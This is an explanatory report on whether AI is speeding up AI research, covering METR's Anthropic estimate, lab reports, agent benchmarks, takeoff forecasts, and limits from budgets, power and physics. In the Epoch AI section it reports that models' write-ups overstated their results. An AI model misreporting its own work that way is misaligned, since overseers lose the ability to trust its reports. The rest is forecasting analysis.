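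The speed-up AI must have given researchers depends heavily on METR's estimate of how much progress has accelerated. Suppose AI caused 80% of the acceleration, algorithms were previously improving tenfold a year, and ideas have not become harder to find. Progress at 1.3 times the earlier pace would then require less than twice the labour, while doubling the pace would require about four times and tripling it about seven times. Several of METR's readings of the data are compatible with a fairly modest gain for each researcher.

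METR's central estimate counts against the strictest kind of compute bottleneck. In the earlier formula where labour and compute are hard to substitute, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. Under the same assumptions, AI would have needed to reach that limit to produce METR's result. At a pace of 1.3, about 2.2 times the labour would be enough, so the bottleneck could still exist.

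Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A commenter on a model by Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates that if coding used to take half of an engineer's time and the other half cannot go faster, useful code can at most double. Either the other work limits output less than this calculation assumes, or much of the extra code contributes little. Another commenter describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

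### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published two reports on its own research in 2026. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the company's measures of research activity, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

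The second, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that their success rate ranged from 79% for checking on training runs to 25% for complex inference code, the software that runs finished models.

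If all research consisted of such tasks and people did the remaining 54% at their old speed, research would go at most 1.85 times as fast, far short of a tenfold speed-up. In March the limit would have been 1.3. The real gain could be larger, because a person can often finish an agent's failed attempt quickly, and because agents make it worth running experiments that nobody would have had time for. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. The gain could also be smaller, because people have to check the results and the tasks they hand over are probably better suited to agents than the rest.

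Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment.

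A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, used there to mean AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). AI could have become important to Gemini's development without raising the growth rate of Google's index, for example if it made up for ideas getting harder to find. The lab's position may also have changed quickly, but an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index.

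Anthropic and Google could also both be right about their own companies, since they have different models and Anthropic's speed-up is measured from a slow period. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models, but METR says the gap may exist either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

### What AI can do without researchers

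METR's assessment measures progress by people and AI together. Tests of AI working alone give less impressive results.

In July 2026, METR introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each further 1% cut in training time takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500.

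Each agent could spend up to $10,000, including the cost of experiments on up to 32 GPUs, and started from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, which gave them horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. People had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that agents find the easy optimizations cheaply, but that their returns then diminish much faster than the returns to human work.

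The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000 instead of $2,500, the horizons rise to $9,400 and $14,400. METR's setup was also probably inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the agents' costs. The finding that the improvements were small is more reliable. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but said most were adjustments to settings that would be less useful on other models.

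In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested something closer to invention by asking models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of their ability to invent.

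These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. An agent that can't devise a new training method may still save researchers days of coding. METR itself found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The agents in the July study were also several months older than the internal models Anthropic was using in October.

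The two kinds of evidence conflict over what should happen next. If AI mostly speeds up coding and routine experiments, the gains should shrink once choosing the right experiments takes up most of the time. Anthropic has some evidence that AI is also getting better at making these choices. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But choosing well among possible next steps is easier than running a research programme for months.

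Measurement is also getting harder as models approach the top of existing tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found this problem with public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), and METR notes that the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated.

### Takeoff forecasts

METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research quickly changed forecasts of how soon AI will surpass human researchers. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites the estimate as its main evidence. All the update's forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters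 also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts depend on how fast progress is now and whether it keeps accelerating. The table shows how many years it would take, at Anthropic's earlier pace, to make the progress projected from November 2026 to the end of 2027 or 2028.

| Pace relative to before October 2025 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
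|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.3× | 1.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Stays at 2× | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Starts at 2× and doubles every year | 3.6 years | 10 years |

For a milestone in 2027, the size of the current speed-up matters about as much as whether it compounds, but by the end of 2028 compounding matters far more. A forecast for 2027 can therefore be right even if the return to research is below the threshold for compounding, as long as AI is already close to replacing the best researchers.

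Faster forecasts depend on the speed-up compounding. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data on its own automation. He expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both forecasts would be badly wrong if the last tasks were much harder to automate than the earlier ones.

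*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This supports the fast forecasts, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of specific bottlenecks. A bottleneck may also become visible only after AI has sped up the rest of the development process.

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, Cunningham and colleagues report. This prediction depends less on compounding, because it could come true with r well below 1, in which case each successor might still take longer to build than the last.

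Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Both estimates come from a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). In earlier work with colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Erdil argued that a shortage of high-quality data could limit AI's capabilities. If so, automating the search for better algorithms would not be enough, because data for many kinds of work would still take years to collect. Erdil's forecast probably depends most on the assumption about how far research labour can replace other inputs.

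Panels of forecasters have given later dates, mostly for different milestones. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. If training compute keeps growing at its present rate, algorithms would have to improve 4.4 times as fast as before if their earlier rate was tenfold a year, or 6 times as fast if it was threefold. Anthropic may already have achieved much of that speed-up, so these odds now look too low. Individual experts also underestimated the change. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

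In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much broader milestone, when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. But faster AI research might bring this milestone forward less than it would an automated AI researcher, because AI would also have to master occupations where results are hard to check and data are scarce.

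## Limits set by money, power and physics

In the fastest takeoff forecasts, AI takes over its own research before growth in computing power slows. Limited budgets and electricity supply could slow that growth by 2030. Chipmakers probably won't reach the physical limit of conventional transistors until the 2030s or 2040s.

### Training budgets and world output

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster at nearly $10 billion in 2025. If the price of the leading cluster rises 3.5-fold a year, as training costs do, it will pass 1% of world output (roughly $120 trillion a year) in 2029. A developer uses a cluster for several years, so a training run that occupies it for a few months accounts for perhaps a tenth of the price. The cost of a single run would pass 1% of world output in about 2031.

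Total spending on data centres is growing much more slowly. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports a Bank of America forecast of $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion by 2028, a rise of about 45% a year. The table extends that growth rate to 2030.

| Year | Leading cluster at 3.5× a year | All data-centre spending | Cluster as a share of that spending | Cluster as a share of world output |
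|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $35 billion | $1.0 trillion | 3.5% | 0.03% |
| 2027 | $120 billion | $1.4 trillion | 8% | 0.1% |
| 2028 | $430 billion | $2.1 trillion | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2029 | $1.5 trillion | $3.0 trillion | 49% | 1.3% |
| 2030 | $5.3 trillion | $4.4 trillion | 119% | 4.4% |

If both trends continued, by 2030 one cluster would cost more than the world spent on data centres, so either cluster costs must grow more slowly or data-centre spending must grow faster before then. Spending by the largest buyers is also growing at the slower of the two rates. Wachter and Wachter (2026) put capital spending by five large American technology companies at $155 billion in 2022 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* gives their estimate for 2027 as $1.09 trillion, which is 44% more than the 2026 forecast and about 19% of all private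 fixed investment in the United States.

Revenue has so far grown almost as fast as training costs. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year at AI companies. If the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic keeps tripling each year from its July 2026 level of $100 billion, it will pass 1% of world output in late 2028. Customers would have to move a noticeable part of all their spending to two companies within about two years, which is possible only if AI does a great deal of work that people are now paid to do.

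The economist Basil Halperin is preparing a paper on this limit, *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, say its concern is that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. AI could relax the limit by making the economy grow faster. Wachter and Wachter estimate the productivity boom that would justify companies' investment, and their model implies average growth of 7% a year instead of 2%. That figure is evidence only of what investors expect.

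If the world economy grew by 7% a year instead of 2%, the cost of the leading cluster would pass 1% of world output only about two months later. Once AI spending reached the largest share of output that investors would accept, it could grow only as fast as the economy, by 7% a year instead of 250%. The flat budget used in earlier calculations is therefore a fair approximation of spending after that point.

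*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar date by similar reasoning. It argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050. At present rates, training compute grows 70-fold, the increase between successive GPT models, in 2.6 years. If growth came only from cheaper chips, the same increase would take almost 11 years.

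### Chips, building sites and electricity

Chip supply may slow the growth of training compute sooner than investors do. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, so the largest runs' share of the world's new chips doubles every year.

Training compute has been able to grow faster than chip output because each run used a small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The largest known data centre has the equivalent of 1.5 million. But if a run uses 3% of the world's AI chips now, a run in five years will need all of them. After that, training compute could grow no faster than chip output. With compute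 growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms still improving threefold, capability would rise by about 10 ECI points a year instead of 14.

Construction plans already point to slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about two and a half times the current record, or 2.2-fold growth a year. Developers can make up some of the difference by training for longer or linking several sites.

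A site that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase in scale at once, because they don't know what the next increase will earn. If they wait for results before paying for each tenfold larger cluster, sustaining fivefold annual growth requires a new cluster every 17 months. Growth falls to threefold a year if a new cluster is built every 2.1 years, and to 2.2-fold if one is built every three years.

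The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, as Kitson reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That is about twice the present amount and equivalent to a constant draw of 114 gigawatts. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) identifies the grid, not chip supply, as the main bottleneck. The IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

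The IEA's projection that total demand will double in five years is hard to reconcile with the growth in chip output. If the computing power of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency improves 55% a year, the recent rate for Nvidia's best chips, their power use grows 1.6-fold a year, or about elevenfold in five years. Total demand would then double only if AI started at about a tenth of the total and nothing else grew. If AI's share was already larger, either growth in chip output will slow or the IEA's figure is too low. Spending forecasts raise the same doubt. Morales reports that the IEA associates the doubling with $4 trillion of spending, while Bank of America's forecast would pass that total before the end of 2028.

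Power demand would reach the grid limit even sooner if the compute for the largest training run grew fivefold a year. The largest AI sites are approaching one gigawatt. If runs stayed the same length, the power needed for the largest one would grow 3.2-fold a year and reach 50 gigawatts in early 2030. One developer would then need as much power as all 93 sites together.

Local opposition adds to the delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of American data-centre projects cancelled because of it, with at least 20 in the first three months of 2026 and $85 billion worth over three years. That is small compared with $1 trillion a year, but developers can't easily replace a site that already has a grid connection.

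Broader reviews are more optimistic about the period up to 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each supply bottleneck would allow, but left open whether developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that exponential growth in compute, data and algorithms is technically feasible until around 2030, and that experts disagree about what happens after that. Both assess what suppliers could provide, which may be more than customers and investors will pay for.

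### Landauer's limit

When a data centre can't get more power, it can do more computing only by using less energy for each operation. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that physics sets a minimum for part of this energy, because erasing information releases heat however good the hardware is.

Consider a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two possible states, and therefore an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At absolute temperature T, this requires heat of at least

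Q = T · (k ln 2) = kT ln 2

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the result is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation. The same energy could erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's limit.

### Why transistors stop far above it

Little of that 250-million-fold gap is available to ordinary chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far engineers could improve CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. (They give Landauer's limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2. The slip doesn't matter here, because their ranges span several orders of magnitude.)

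Reliability is one limit on how little energy a transistor can use per switch. A transistor holds a bit in place with an energy barrier, and random heat carries the bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of roughly e^(-E/kT). At E = kT ln 2 this probability is one half, so the bit is too unreliable to use. At 40 kT it is about 4 × 10^-18. But an H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, that probability produces about 60 errors a second. Ho and colleagues allow between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch, or about 7 to 240 kT.

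An operation also requires many transistors to switch. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs roughly 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. The circuits that control it could raise this to 3,000.

Then there are the wires. Each switch has to charge a wire, and the energy depends on the wire's length and the square of the voltage. Adding the two costs gives

energy per operation = n · q + n · c · d · V²

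where n is the number of switches, q the heat from each one, c the wire's capacitance per metre, d its length and V the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage helps a lot until the transistor can no longer tell on from off reliably. Ho and colleagues consider 0.1 volts the lowest realistic value, compared with about 0.7 today.

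Trying many combinations of these values gave an average limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency at equal precision. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way. The estimate is generous because the only wires it counts are the short ones inside the arithmetic circuits. On current chips, fetching one bit from memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, over thirty times as much as a 16-bit operation.

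The next table converts this headroom into dates, starting from the H100's release in 2022. The slower rate is a doubling of efficiency every 2.7 years, which Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic. The faster rate is 55% a year, which Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Remaining improvement over the H100 | Limit reached if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years | Limit reached at 55% a year |
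|---|---|---|
| 41-fold (low) | 2037 | 2031 |
| 207-fold (central) | 2043 | 2034 |
| 1,040-fold (high) | 2049 | 2038 |

The later dates are more plausible because the 55% rate includes one-time gains from specialised circuits. Progress would probably also slow before reaching the limit, as each remaining improvement became harder to make.

Electricity would eventually set a minimum price for computing too. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if chips became free, computing could get only 11 times cheaper without better energy efficiency. With the full 207-fold improvement in efficiency and flat electricity prices, it could get about 2,300 times cheaper. At the current rate of 1.49-fold a year, improvements in chip price-performance would reach that limit in 19 years.

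At the slope implied by today's growth rates, a 207-fold increase in compute would raise ECI by about 27 points, which is roughly two years of progress at the current pace.

Some designs could get below this limit. Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, in which every step can run backwards, avoids that energy loss in principle. It would also recover the electrical energy in its circuits instead of turning it into heat. To do so, it has to move charge slowly, so it would need more chips to reach the same speed, and engineers would have to redesign the circuits substantially. Ho and colleagues also exclude optical connections, devices that store information in electron spin, and chips that compute inside their memory. Optical connections and in-memory computing could reduce the energy used to move data, which is where conventional chips waste the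 most energy. None of these has yet replaced conventional transistors in large-scale AI training.

### No known floor for algorithms

Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy for an operation. Nobody has a comparable formula for the minimum number of operations needed to learn a skill. Some minimum must exist, because a system has to process at least the information that the skill depends on, but it could be far below what current methods use.

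People often cite the human brain as evidence that AI could be much more efficient. The brain runs on about 20 watts. A common guess is that it does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, though other estimates are a hundred or more times higher or lower. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain would perform about 10^24 operations in a person's first thirty years, one twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

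The comparison between brains and language models is disputed, partly because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model starts from random numbers. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an operation in a neuron. And a language model learns far more facts than any person, so the two aren't producing the same thing. The brain is reasonable evidence that methods much more efficient than today's exist, but not that researchers will find them soon.

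In the nearer term, research itself may limit algorithmic gains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts past gains at 2- to 6-fold a year and describes disagreement over whether scarce energy and high-quality data will force developers to change their approach. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes the economist Phil Trammell's suggestion that millions of AI researchers may be hard to use well if nobody can divide the work among them and recombine the results.

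### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues offer the most detailed forecast of a slowdown. From their assumption that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, they derive

growth of time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. Its estimated value is 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the tasks a model can do by 37%. The term λ/β accounts for the better algorithms that come from more research. Its assumed value is about 0.95, which raises the total gain from a doubling to about 85%.

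The modeled slowdown begins in about 2028, in line with OpenAI's projections, and after 2030 compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. The delays are relative to a future in which the old trend continues.

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| Month-long tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
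| Week-long tasks at 50% reliability, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them comes after 2028. The last row comes from a version of the model in which γ falls as compute grows. This version fits the test data slightly better because the largest Llama and Qwen models did a little worse than a straight line predicted. But those data cover only two model families, and a small bend in the line lengthens a delay from two years to seven, so the exact delays are very uncertain.

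The forecast's starting point may also be too low, because time horizons have recently grown faster than most forecasters expected. Each extra doubling before 2028 leaves developers one fewer to achieve at the slower rate.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a different assumption about research. In its model, the pace of progress is proportional to

φ(F) · (research compute)^(1/2)

where F is the current level of capability and φ is the productivity of research at that level. Quadrupling the research compute doubles the pace. If compute stops growing, progress therefore continues at its present speed, and it even accelerates as more capable AI makes research more productive. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress under fixed compute eventually fades away.

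The fading would take a few years, however. With fixed experimental compute, their equation implies that algorithmic progress slows as

a(t) = a(0) / (1 + β · a(0) · t)

where a is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year when compute stops growing, and λ is 1, so that β is about 1.05. Progress would then fall to half its speed after ten months and to a quarter after two and a half years. Over the first few months the two models would look much alike. They diverge later because *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a period in which AI has already automated machine-learning engineering, and Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude a software loop that runs without more compute.

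### A ceiling on compute and a ceiling on capability

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Together, a physical limit on chips and a limit on power would stop growth in compute but not in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, capability would rise by 5.6 ECI points a year, or 40% of the current pace.

Developers can also use more computation on a model after computing power stops growing. A data centre that never expands performs as many operations next year as this year, so they can train one model for longer, or let it spend longer on a hard problem. These gains are smaller than those from exponential growth because each doubling takes longer than the last. Doubling the length of a six-month run takes an extra six months, and doubling it again takes another year.

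Capability could still level off if better algorithms work only at larger scale. If half of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms depends on growing compute, capability rises more slowly, by 2.8 ECI points a year. If all of it does, capability eventually stops rising.
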